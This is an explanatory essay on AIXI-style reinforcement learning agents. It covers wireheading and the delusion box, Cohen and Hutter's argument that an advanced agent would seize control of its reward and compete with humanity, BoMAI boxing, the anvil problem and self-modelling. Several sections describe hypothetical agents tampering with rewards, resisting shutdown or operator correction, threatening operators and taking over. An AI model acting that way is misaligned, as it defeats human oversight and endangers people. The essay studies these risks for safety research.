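In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau define a "survival agent", whose utility at each step is 1 if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They then compare the reward-seeking agent with it.

Their main result covers a special case with only two possible programs, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output zeros. The original agent can set the box to give a reward of 1 at every step. If something replaces it with the simpleton, the reward falls to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility function. Because the reward-maximising agent and the survival agent maximise the same quantity, their ideal versions, which know the true environment, behave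 identically.

The reward-seeking agent values survival only because the simpleton would stop the reward. If the simpleton instead kept the box at 1 forever, the agent would lose nothing by being replaced, and the equivalence would fail. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, although they think the special case has a more general meaning.

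The other agents face different trade-offs once something can change their code. The goal-seeking agent might first find a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. For the prediction-seeking agent, looking out for danger means accepting observations it can't predict, which lowers its utility. The knowledge-seeking agent has to stay intact to go on learning, but that alone doesn't satisfy it. Even the survival agent, like AIXI, may stop exploring too soon, for example in an environment that deletes its code for one step whenever it tries a certain action.

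### From a magic box to a struggle for control

The delusion box gives an agent an easy way to tamper, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would find its own way, and that this could bring it into conflict with people. Michael Cohen, the lead author, goes through the argument's six assumptions in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

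The argument begins with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always correct, which rules out the objection that somebody chose the wrong goal. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as a reward. Two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has received so far: the reward is the number on the box (the "distal" hypothesis), or it is the number that the camera sees (the "proximal" one).

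The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal one predicts 1. The camera sees the paper, so the agent receives 1 and discards the distal hypothesis. The test can't favour the distal hypothesis because every reward comes through the camera. The agent then has a reason to control what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world.

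Cohen assumes that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. The main objection comes from the researcher Alex Turner, who argues that reward is not what trained systems optimise for. The interviewer compares training to breeding from the best-behaved dog in each litter, where the dogs improve without needing to know that anyone is selecting them. Evolution seems to be another example, since it selected people for having descendants, yet few people make that their aim.

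Cohen replied that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what to do, and could then interfere with that observation. He added that evolution is slow and tests behaviour only in real lives, whereas a training algorithm can test it in imagined situations. He accepted that a badly selected agent might not maximise reward in any meaningful sense. The objection weakens predictions about trained neural networks, but not predictions about AIXI, which maximises reward by definition and considers every computable hypothesis about where reward comes from.

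**The agent plans rationally when it is uncertain.** This means it tests a hypothesis when the value of the information outweighs the loss from testing. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe a counterexample, an agent that judges each plan by the worst prediction among its plausible models.

Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.6 under both of two models, while tampering earns 1 under the first and 0.1 under the second, in which it displeases the operators. An agent that assigns the models probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and averages over them, as AIXI does, values tampering at 0.73 and chooses it. The pessimistic agent values tampering at 0.1 and works honestly. When all its options look bad, it asks a human mentor to act. Cohen answers his own counterexample by arguing that someone has to build such an agent deliberately, and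 that ordinary progress is likely to produce agents that do test their hypotheses.

**The proximal hypothesis is not much less plausible than the distal one.** An agent whose work requires it to understand cameras and computers already has most of what it needs to describe the proximal hypothesis. A chess program is the clearest exception, because "I am rewarded for winning at chess" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a planet with a computer that simulates chess and sends out rewards. Cohen thinks a rational chess agent would never bother to test the second hypothesis.

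For AIXI, whether a test is worthwhile depends on how many more bits the proximal program needs than the distal one. Suppose it needs 20 more, so AIXI gives it odds of about one in a million. Suppose also that testing means giving up 1 unit of reward and that, if the proximal program is right, tampering will then gain 0.4 per step. The test is worthwhile only if at least 2.6 million steps remain, and each further bit doubles that number. The choice of universal machine affects the lengths of both programs, so this assumption can't hold for every version of AIXI.

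The interviewer suggested teaching the agent that some readings don't count, perhaps by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to cancel the reward. Cohen answered that the proximal hypothesis would become "the number the camera sees when nobody presses the button". This version is slightly longer but still fits everything the agent has observed. He thought researchers should investigate whether enough such complications could make the agent ignore the proximal hypothesis.

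**Testing the hypotheses gives up little reward.** A clever agent can usually devise an experiment that meets this condition, but even that experiment may not be worthwhile for an agent that maximises only its next few rewards. Cohen accepts this exception too. He is less comfortable with longer horizons, because an agent that maximises its reward over the next hour might try to break the clock that marks the end of the hour, which would give it more time to carry out a larger plan.

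**Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward.** The interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't hold up pieces of paper or change a line in its own code. Cohen replied that people would notice and shut it down, so neither plan would keep the reward high for long. A long-term planner would also keep reducing small risks, and would build a defence against comets if that raised its chance of keeping maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. A stronger objection is that no such course of action may exist, especially if people restrict what the agent can do. Cohen expects that an agent with a rich enough set of actions could probably find one, but that is a judgement about the world and doesn't follow from the theory of agents.

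**A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less advanced opponents if winning is possible.** People might use other advanced systems to defend themselves. Cohen argued that these systems would also tamper with their rewards if they could. The strongest agent could therefore offer to secure their rewards forever, and they would have no reason to refuse. Making one agent's reward depend on another's failure would also be unstable, because a small advantage could decide the contest. This argument assumes that the defending systems are long-term maximisers. It would not obviously apply to systems that imitate people, which Cohen considers safer.

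If all six assumptions hold, the agent and humanity compete for the same resources. People need energy to grow food, and the agent can always use a little more energy to protect its reward. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

AIXI meets the first two assumptions by definition, and the fourth is plausible if its horizon is long. The third depends on the universal machine, and the last two depend on what is possible in the world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that AIXI will probably come to believe that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If some policy would then let it take over the world and maximise that reward, AIXI "would find that policy and execute it".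 The most important condition is that such a policy exists, which the quoted sentence does not establish.

### An exception in a sealed room

Cohen and his colleagues also designed BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a reward maximiser that should eventually have no reason to seek power over the outside world. They describe it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020).

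BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. It works in episodes and maximises only the reward for the current one. The operator can press a button to leave, but the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives 0 for any remaining steps. By the time its text can affect anything outside, that episode's rewards are already fixed. The room is meant to make every plan to affect the outside world useless, just as using 50 steps to protect the reward was useless with a 50-step horizon in the earlier calculation.

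*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) analyses such problems with causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions can affect its rewards. A similar diagram for BoMAI has no path that leads from an action, through the outside world, to a reward in the same episode. This doesn't guarantee that BoMAI is safe, because it has to learn how its situation works and might learn something false. For example, it might believe that its reward is whatever the computer's memory eventually contains. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that would alter the memory after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this false belief fits past observations as well as the true one does.

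To discourage such beliefs, Cohen and colleagues changed the prior. Each of BoMAI's world-models has a limited number of memory cells for calculations during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. A model that follows outside events during the episode should need more cells than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. The prior multiplies a model's weight by *β*, a number between 0 and 1, once for each cell. With *β* = 0.01, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 10²⁰. The 2021 version also counts the size of the model's table of rules, since a model could otherwise use a larger table as extra memory.

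BoMAI acts on its most probable model, whereas AIXI averages over all its models. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions. The probability that the mentor does so depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn from the mentor, and it falls towards zero over time.

Two theorems describe BoMAI's long-run behaviour. The first is that, with probability 1, any shortfall in its expected reward per episode relative to the mentor's shrinks to zero. The second concerns "benign" models, in which an episode's actions cannot affect that episode's reward through the outside world. As *β* approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

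The first theorem assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true way of choosing actions. The second also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence of this among successful game-playing programs and found that those for larger environments used more memory. They present this only as a sign that the assumption can be tested. The second theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the physical argument requires a room that no information can escape.

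BoMAI's safety restrictions considerably limit its usefulness, because it cannot act on the outside world directly and people have to understand its answers and carry them out. It is rewarded for convincing the operator, and a convincing answer might be wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal, so that the operators gradually become better judges. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would be hard to make credible, because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

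BoMAI is also "wildly intractable", since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The second theorem does not establish how many episodes must pass before BoMAI uses only benign models. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Their argument for this is informal, and the proof does not cover those early episodes.

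## The view that AIXI cannot represent itself as part of the world

An agent has a reason to protect its machine only if it expects to lose reward when the machine stops. The examples of the asteroid and the person with the plug depend on AIXI having this expectation. Some critics doubt that AIXI could form it, because the formula places the agent outside the world it reasons about. They think AIXI might take over its reward button and later destroy its own processor by dropping an anvil on it.

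### The boundary in the formula

Every environment program takes in actions and prints percepts. It can simulate the robot's arm, its camera and the room where its processor stands, but the next action always comes from outside the program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe the game is simulating him. The Cartesian boundary is the assumption that the agent's computation lies outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. It is named after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances.

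Even without this division of labour, no environment program could contain AIXI, because environment programs are computable and Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not. A program can at most contain a computable imitation that has so far acted as AIXI would. If somebody did build AIXI on a hypothetical computer that could run uncomputable processes, no evidence could lead it to conclude that this computer was running AIXI.

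AIXI-tl is computable but has a similar difficulty. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a dialogue, argues that AIXI-tl is too large to fit among its own hypotheses. The main obstacle is running time, since the algorithm's text is fairly short. AIXI-tl may have to run every policy program in each cycle, so none of those programs has enough time to simulate it step by step. A policy program might still contain useful information about AIXI-tl, just as a spectator can predict that a chess computer will beat a beginner without working out its moves.

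A limit of this kind applies to any embedded agent, meaning one that is a physical part of the world it reasons about. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models such an agent as a small machine running inside a larger computation, for example as a pattern of cells in the Game of Life. The environment that contains the agent always has more capacity than the agent does. People can't fully simulate their own brains either. The serious complaint about AIXI is therefore that the boundary between agent and environment makes it predict the wrong things when something happens to its machine, rather than that its model of itself is incomplete.

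### The anvil problem

Suppose that AIXI runs on an impossibly powerful processor inside a robot and receives reward for scientific discoveries. It does so well that its owners let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on the processor to see what happens. Yudkowsky called this the anvil problem.

The argument that AIXI would make this mistake depends on the lengths of programs. One environment program simulates the laboratory and halts when the anvil lands. Another simulates it equally well but leaves out the instruction to halt, and keeps printing output forever. If the instruction adds 10 bits, the program that halts has about a thousandth of the other's weight. Experience can't change this ratio before the anvil lands, because AIXI has never received a last percept.

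Bensinger's defender of AIXI proposes a special symbol for death, which no other symbol may follow. The critic replies that a predictor that has seen only 0s and 1s will never strongly expect a 2. Bensinger compares the predictor to a person whose toaster has repeatedly burned them in strange ways. The person might well expect another burn, but would be unlikely to conclude that the universe will end the next time they make toast.

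What AIXI would expect instead depends on its history. Bensinger suggests that if dirt on the lens has sometimes obscured its view, AIXI might expect to see more clearly after its camera is smashed.

### What AIXI could learn about being crushed

One of three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on Bensinger's argument replied that it makes no real difference whether percepts stop. An environment program can represent a crushed processor as an endless series of black images with the lowest possible reward. AIXI would then avoid the anvil for the same reason it avoids anything else with a low reward, without needing a concept of death.

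This changes the comparison of program lengths. Consider a program that simulates the physics of the laboratory and reads each percept from the wire behind the camera. Once the anvil has cut the wire, the program prints black images with no extra instructions. A program that kept printing images of the laboratory would need a special rule exempting this camera from the effects of anvils. If that rule adds 10 bits, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of black images. A commenter on the dialogue made roughly this argument. Another answered that every useful program already has to single out the robot, because it must specify where to insert AIXI's actions and where to read its percepts. Which program is shorter therefore depends on the details and on the universal machine.

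Indirect experience could also help. One commenter imagined AIXI controlling six machines in different places that share their data. Each time a machine is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place. After losing five, it would have good reason to expect that losing the sixth would leave it unable to see or act anywhere. Cole Wyeth, who discussed the problem with Hutter, summarised Hutter's view in a comment on Bensinger's dialogue. AIXI would watch its own arm through its camera, as people watch their hands while they write, and would build a model of its hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces its actions. Hutter therefore didn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice.

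AIXI's own past can mislead it, though, because it has come back from every shutdown it has experienced. It receives no percepts while the power is off, so a night without power takes up no time steps. AIXI sees the laboratory clock jump from six in the evening to eight in the morning, and the rewards continue as before. An operator who switched AIXI off every evening would teach it that losing power does not reduce its rewards.

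The anonymous researcher also pointed out that any learner, human or artificial, may destroy itself before it has learned what is dangerous. A commenter agreed, saying that his children would have been maimed or killed if their parents hadn't watched them. Bensinger accepted that children make such mistakes, and that the ability to think of oneself as a physical thing isn't enough to prevent them. He thought the important question was whether AIXI would ever "grow up" into a consistently rational agent.

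### Teaching by punishment

Bensinger's defender proposes that a human supervisor teach AIXI about a cliff before it falls off, as parents teach children. The supervisor would lower AIXI's reward a little as it approaches the edge, and a little more with each further step. AIXI is very good at extending patterns, so it should predict that going over the edge would be worse still. The anonymous researcher likewise thought that a designer could use bad rewards to teach AIXI, as adults do with children.

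Bensinger's critic has three objections. First, AIXI would learn only what its supervisors consider dangerous. If it met a danger they didn't recognise, it might correctly predict that nobody would press the punishment button, and carry on.

Second, small punishments might not outweigh a large possible reward. Suppose AIXI loses 6 points in total by walking to the edge, and assigns a 1 per cent chance to finding 1,000 points at the bottom. The expected reward from jumping is 10 points, so AIXI jumps. To prevent this, the supervisor has to make AIXI expect a loss at the bottom about as large as all the reward it could still earn. Avoiding that loss might then dominate everything else AIXI did.

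Third, AIXI would notice that punishments come only when a hand is near the button. It might then wait until nobody was there and walk to the edge, where it would receive no punishment.

The third objection assumes that AIXI would think the test worthwhile, which depends on its beliefs and its horizon, as the examples of exploration showed. The anonymous researcher saw AIXI's limited curiosity as an advantage here. AIXI explores no more than its expected reward justifies, so supervisors might be able to control it until it settled on a view of the world that it saw no reason to test. He granted that this could be very hard over a long period.

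### Death as missing probability

Besides black images, AIXI's formula has another way to represent death, which Wyeth pointed out in answer to Bensinger. Some environment programs run forever without printing another percept. If programs with 20 per cent of the remaining weight do this after a certain action, the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to only 80 per cent. Mathematicians call such an incomplete set of probabilities a semimeasure, and Wyeth and Hutter interpret the missing 20 per cent as the chance that the interaction ends.

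*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, treats the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Whether the agent seeks or avoids death depends on the range of its rewards.

In AIXI's formula, programs that print nothing more add nothing to the expected total, so death has the same value as a reward of 0 at every later step. Suppose AIXI can either work safely for ten steps with a reward of 0.3 each, or drop the anvil and die at once. Working is worth 3 and dying is worth 0, so AIXI chooses to work. If every reward were lower by 1, working would be worth −7 and dying would still be worth 0, so AIXI would drop the anvil.

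The subtraction lowers the value of every outcome except death. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no future is worse than death, and if they all lie between −1 and 0, no future is better. If rewards can be positive or negative, whether the agent prefers death depends on the rewards it expects over the rest of its life.

This causes a problem for teaching by punishment. Frequent negative rewards may keep AIXI away from the cliff but also make it prefer dying to living. If it expected an average of −0.1 per step from now on, for example, it would prefer its percepts to end. The supervisor could avoid this by keeping every reward positive, using, say, 0.1 as a punishment and 0.9 as praise. But that works only if AIXI represents death as missing probability. If it expects black images instead, it must also predict the reward that comes with them, and it could predict a high one.

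AIXI's estimate of this risk also tends to fall as it gets older. If programs with 20 per cent of the weight predict that an action will end its percepts, and AIXI survives the action, it discards those programs. Programs that predict a later end remain, but Wyeth notes that the probability of an ending eventually approaches zero. An ending can still be the most plausible prediction in a particular case. An AIXI that had survived a long series of dangerous experiments by luck would therefore have discarded many of the programs that predicted the experiments would end its percepts.

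### Changes that training cannot teach

The anonymous researcher gave another example of a change that AIXI could handle. Suppose a fault at step 718 swaps two of its actions, so that the command for the left arm moves the right one. This is the same as a world whose rules always included a swap of those commands at step 718, and a short program can describe that world. AIXI would see the wrong arm move and adjust.

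A change in how the processor chooses actions is harder, because the formula assumes that AIXI will go on choosing the best action at every later step. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue described a partial solution. An environment program can ignore AIXI's actions after a certain point and give control of the robot to another agent that the program simulates. AIXI could then see that damaging this second agent would lower its own reward. Replying to a similar suggestion, Bensinger said that useful hypotheses of this kind exist, but he doubted that AIXI would give them a reasonable prior probability.

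| Change to the machine | How an environment program can represent it | What AIXI can learn from training |
|---|---|---|
| A broken camera or arm | Black images, or commands with no effect | Almost everything, because AIXI can lose a part and continue |
| Two exchanged actions | The same world with two inputs exchanged | Everything, after a few attempts |
| Permanent loss of power | Black images with a fixed reward, or a program that prints nothing more | Only what it can infer from lost parts and other machines |
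| A change in how it chooses actions | A world that ignores its actions and simulates a different agent | Very little before the change happens |
| A rewrite that it must carry out itself | No action corresponds to it, unless the designer adds one | Nothing |

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of the Singularity Institute) designed a game to illustrate the last row. A robot carrying cargo worth $1 meets a trader carrying cargo worth $100. The trader will drop its cargo if it can be sure that the robot will do the same. To check, the trader reads the first eight registers of the robot's memory, which must contain a short program that drops the cargo and then waits. A simple fixed program always wins this game, but AIXI-tl never does, even if the game repeats forever. AIXI-tl controls only its output register, and the other registers always contain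 AIXI-tl itself.

In a second game, the robot and its partner each earn 2 if both cooperate. The robot can earn 3 by exploiting a cooperative partner, but it needs a long calculation to find out how. The partner defects whenever it detects heat from the robot's processor, and then both earn 1. AIXI-tl runs an enormous calculation before every action, including cooperating, so its processor always heats up.

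The designer could connect AIXI-tl's output to its program memory, but then its first action might overwrite the program with something useless, and the theorem about its performance would no longer apply. One commenter suggested a safer arrangement. The machine would save a copy of AIXI-tl outside the eight registers that the trader reads, run whatever program AIXI-tl had just written, and then restore the copy. Writing the program would be just another action for AIXI-tl. It could then learn to win the first game, though it still wouldn't represent the saved copy as its own program.

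The games are therefore weaker evidence about AIXI-tl's intelligence than they seem, since another choice of outputs removes the first failure. But they do show that Hutter's guarantee assumes nothing about the agent matters except its actions. This assumption can fail for a real computer, because others can read its memory and it gives off heat.

### The challenge of cooperating with a copy

Yudkowsky's 2003 challenge to AIXI-tl relied on a different weakness. He promised readers of a mailing list on general AI a task that careful reasoning could solve but AIXI-tl could not. The task would be physically possible, intuitively fair, and similar to important real situations, and success would be measured only by reward.

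Shane Legg guessed that the task would involve Gödel's theorem, and that AIXI-tl might have to judge mathematical statements, including some that a given system can neither prove nor disprove. Yudkowsky rejected this idea, arguing that AIXI-tl would lose reward for wrong answers and gradually learn the examiner's marking procedure. He expected it to do far better than people in any fair contest of this kind.

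His own challenge involved cooperation with a copy. The usual form of this problem is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses as its main example. Two identical agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Because the agents and their information are identical, they will make the same choice, so either both earn 2 or both earn 1.

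A person who knew the opponent was an exact copy could reason that cooperating would earn 2. AIXI-tl cannot easily use this knowledge. None of its policy programs has time to simulate the opponent, and its formula treats its own action as an input from outside the world, not as the result of a calculation that the opponent is also running. If AIXI-tl takes the opponent's choice as fixed, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating.

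AIXI can also cooperate in another way if the game repeats. "The other player does whatever I do" is a short environment program that doesn't need to describe copies. Suppose both players have defected so far, and AIXI gives this program a probability of 1 per cent and "the other player always defects" a probability of 99 per cent. Cooperating once lowers its expected reward in that round from 1 to 0.02. If the other player does mirror it, each later round will bring 2 instead of 1, which adds 0.01 to the expected reward of each. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile if more than 98 rounds remain after it. The copy makes the same calculation and cooperates in the same round. Both players receive 2 and discard the hypothesis that the other always defects.

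AIXI can thus learn that a copy behaves as it does, but the Cartesian boundary prevents it from working this out in advance from an understanding of how both of them choose. This matters most when the game is played only once. Even then, philosophers disagree about whether cooperating is rational. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither player's choice causes the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because that choice would be the best news about the outcome.

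### Letting the agent predict its own actions

The most direct way to remove the boundary is to have each hypothesis predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the first gives a 90 per cent chance that the agent will go left while the second gives 10 per cent. If joint AIXI goes left, its belief in the first hypothesis rises to 90 per cent. Ordinary AIXI's belief would stay at 50 per cent, because its environment programs do not predict its actions.

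Researchers had generally assumed that such an agent would fail, but hadn't proved it. Wyeth and Hutter found a partial failure in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's method of prediction never becomes reliably certain that the next reward will equal the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI's method learns this quickly. Joint AIXI's method fails to because its hypotheses must also account for the actions, and no computable hypothesis can account for these sequences.

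An imaginary adversary chooses the sequences. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also proved that a small change, normalisation, fixes the fault for computable, deterministic environments. Normalisation rescales the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to 1, but this also removes the missing probability that stood for death. The repaired predictor always expects another percept, so it could represent death only as something like endless black images.

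Wyeth and Hutter prefer an older design, reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers developed. Its hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that Kim and Lee also used for AIQI. The hypotheses can therefore include agents like reflective AIXI itself, so it can consider the process that produces its own actions. A computer could approach one such oracle through a series of improving answers, which Wyeth and Hutter see as a route to a practical approximation. But the design still assumes unlimited computation, and they don't know how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself. They are less convinced by a more radical proposal from Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is just a set of bits in the environment's memory. This proposal seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

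### Agents that include themselves in their universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a team mainly at Google that includes Hutter, develops self-prediction into a general theory. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including how the agent itself chooses actions.

The main mathematical obstacle appears when two such agents meet. For the first agent's predictions to become accurate, its hypotheses should include the second agent's policy. But adding that policy changes what the first agent expects, and so may change its best policy. The second agent then has to add this new policy to its hypotheses, which may change its behaviour too. The agents need a set of hypotheses that already includes the best policies of agents who use that same set. Earlier work had solved this problem for agents that stay outside their environments. The Google team defined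 a predictor that can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and proved that it exists.

If an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth. Such agents also provably come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that recognises its opponent as a copy will expect the copy to choose as it does, and will cooperate. Agents are guaranteed to form correct beliefs about how similar they are only under additional conditions.

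The simplicity prior encourages an agent to expect such similarities because it gives universes with similar agents more initial weight. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000. Describing two copies takes only a little more than 1,000, because the second description can refer to the first. This gives a formal answer to the 2003 challenge, though for a new agent rather than for AIXI-tl.

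The theory also suggests an answer to the anvil problem. Bensinger complained that an AIXI-like agent could never apply what happened to its twin directly to itself. An agent that predicts its own actions with the same model it uses for others could do so. If it saw damage make other machines of its kind behave erratically, it could predict that similar damage would do the same to it. But the main theorems concern prediction and equilibrium, and don't establish how soon such an agent would learn to avoid that damage.

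### Protecting a machine without knowing that it is oneself

An agent designed like AIXI can value survival as a means to reward without knowing that it is a machine. It only has to expect that an event in the world will reduce its later rewards. In the earlier example with a horizon of 1,000 steps, AIXI gave up 50 steps of reward to remove a risk. It would give up the same amount to stop someone from unplugging its processor if it put the chance that unplugging would end its rewards above 5 per cent.

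Its estimate could easily fall below that. If it has been switched off every night without losing any reward, it may let the person unplug it. The estimate could be much higher if it has lost several of its machines for good, or if its model of physics implies that a processor without power produces no reward. If it expects mostly negative rewards, and represents the loss of power as missing probability, it might unplug the processor itself. Whether AIXI would fight to stay switched on or destroy itself therefore depends on its experiences and rewards.

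AIXI can learn to protect its camera and reward wire by losing them for a while. It would have much less reason to protect the memory that holds its program, because its formula assumes that it will always choose the best action. Operators might therefore find it easier to rewrite AIXI's program than to disconnect its reward.

An agent that could predict its own actions would be less likely to make this mistake. If it foresaw that its program would earn less reward after a change, it would have a reason to prevent the change, whether it came from a falling anvil or an operator correcting a fault.

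## Can a universal agent be given a goal about the world?

Hutter built AIXI for reinforcement learning, so its formula adds up rewards. Another designer could replace the rewards in the square brackets with a different quantity. The rival views of AIXI first differ on what this would achieve. If a small change can give the agent a goal about the world, AIXI lacks one only because of how its formula was written, but if every change runs into the same difficulty, the problem affects any agent that considers all computable worlds.

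### Scoring a whole history

The easiest change replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function *U* that gives a number to every complete history of actions and percepts. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, analysed agents of this kind. The goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents that Ring and Orseau tried out with the delusion box also score something other than reward. Anja Heinisch, in *universal agents and utility functions*, made the change in Hutter's own formula:

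[*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*] becomes *U*(*a₁o₁*…*aₘoₘ*)

AIXI's reward is a special case, because *U* could add up the rewards in the history. Heinisch pictured ordinary AIXI as watching bars on a screen and trying to make them as high as possible, without connecting them to any pattern in the world. With a utility function, the designer could choose the patterns. She considered this strictly safer than giving rewards but also strictly harder, because the designer has to finish the function before the agent starts, while a teacher can judge each result as it comes.

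The extra safety comes from the history recording what the agent did as well as what it saw. In the earlier example, a robot taped a photograph of a happy puppy over its camera. A designer could now give a utility of 0 to every history in which the robot uses its printer. But the robot might then persuade a visitor to print the photograph, and the designer would need another rule. A participant in a LessWrong discussion described the same pattern, in which an agent forbidden to put on rose-tinted spectacles builds a second agent to put them on for it.

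Alex Mennen, in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, concluded that the rule against tampering would have to be perfect, since the agent would exploit any flaw in it. Heinisch later gave an example of such a flaw. The designers give high scores to histories that seem to show the rescue of a damsel in distress, and the agent earns a high score by rescuing the princess in a Super Mario game. The designers correctly describe what a rescue looks like but misjudge what is most likely to produce those percepts.

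Dewey also proposed an agent that starts with many candidate utility functions, all still defined over histories, and learns from experience which is right. The designer doesn't have to choose one in advance, but does have to specify what counts as evidence for each.

### Scoring the program behind the history

Mennen's own proposal goes further. An environment program, together with the agent's actions, determines everything that happens in the simulated world, including events that the agent cannot see. AIXI's formula already contains a sum over these programs. Mennen moved the square brackets inside that sum, so that the utility could depend on the program *q*:

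Σ(*q* : *U*(*q*, *a₁*…*aₘ*) = *o₁*…*oₘ*) *u*(*q*, *a₁*…*aₘ*) × 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*))

(Here *U* is the universal Turing machine again, and *u* is the utility function.)

Suppose that in the puppy example, *u* counts the steps on which the robot is with the simulated puppy. Over 100 steps, following the puppy still scores 80, but pointing the camera at the photograph scores 0 instead of 95, because in the program the puppy is then sitting alone. The agent therefore follows the puppy. Mennen wrote that with this formula there was "no danger of the agent wireheading".

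Heinisch then proved that scoring programs and scoring histories are equally expressive. Suppose two programs fit a complete history, with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, and *u* gives 10 to the first and 0 to the second. The weighted average is 8. If we give this history a utility of 8, and give every other history its own average, the agent will make the same choices as Mennen's. A utility function over histories can therefore encode a goal about the world, provided someone has already worked out how much utility each program should get. Heinisch preferred to score programs directly, because converting the scores involves dividing by a quantity that no computer can calculate.

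She also argued that an agent with a well-specified utility function would not build a delusion box. Her proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that the designer has identified every environment program in which some action creates the box, and has given that action a utility of 0 there. Mennen's formula allows for a goal about the world, but the designer still has to write a function that can detect a puppy, or a box, in any program.

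### Finding gliders in an unfamiliar program

In a 2012 exchange, Yudkowsky granted that AIXI could optimise any function of its sense data and suggested a simple test case for the harder problem. The universe would be something like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four generations, shifted one cell diagonally.

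The task is to specify an agent, with unlimited computing power, that behaves as if its goal were to make gliders. The designer may not tell the agent in advance that its world is a grid of cells, and the agent's hypotheses must cover every kind of program, as AIXI's do. Yudkowsky called this an unsolved problem.

Even in this tiny universe, programs that predict the same percepts can have little in common inside:

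| What the program stores | Where a glider would be |
|---|---|
| A 1 or a 0 for every cell | Five 1s in the right arrangement |
| The coordinates of the live cells | Five pairs of numbers with the right differences |
| Each distinct block of cells once, with its state many generations later | Often in no single place, and missing from the generations that the program skips |
| Only what the agent's sensor will show | Nowhere, unless it passes in front of the sensor |

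A rule for counting gliders that is written for one kind of program would fail on the others. A more general rule could count anything that we can translate into a moving group of five cells, but with enough freedom in the translation, a counter that goes up by one at each step would also count as a glider. The agent could then reach an enormous score without changing anything we care about. A strict rule avoids this, but it may miss the gliders in the true program.

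The same difficulty arises with more familiar goals. We could define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and count the diamonds in any program that keeps a list of atoms. But a program that simulates quantum fields has no such list. And if physicists later discovered something more fundamental than quantum fields, the designer would have written the rule for counting diamonds before anyone knew what to look for.

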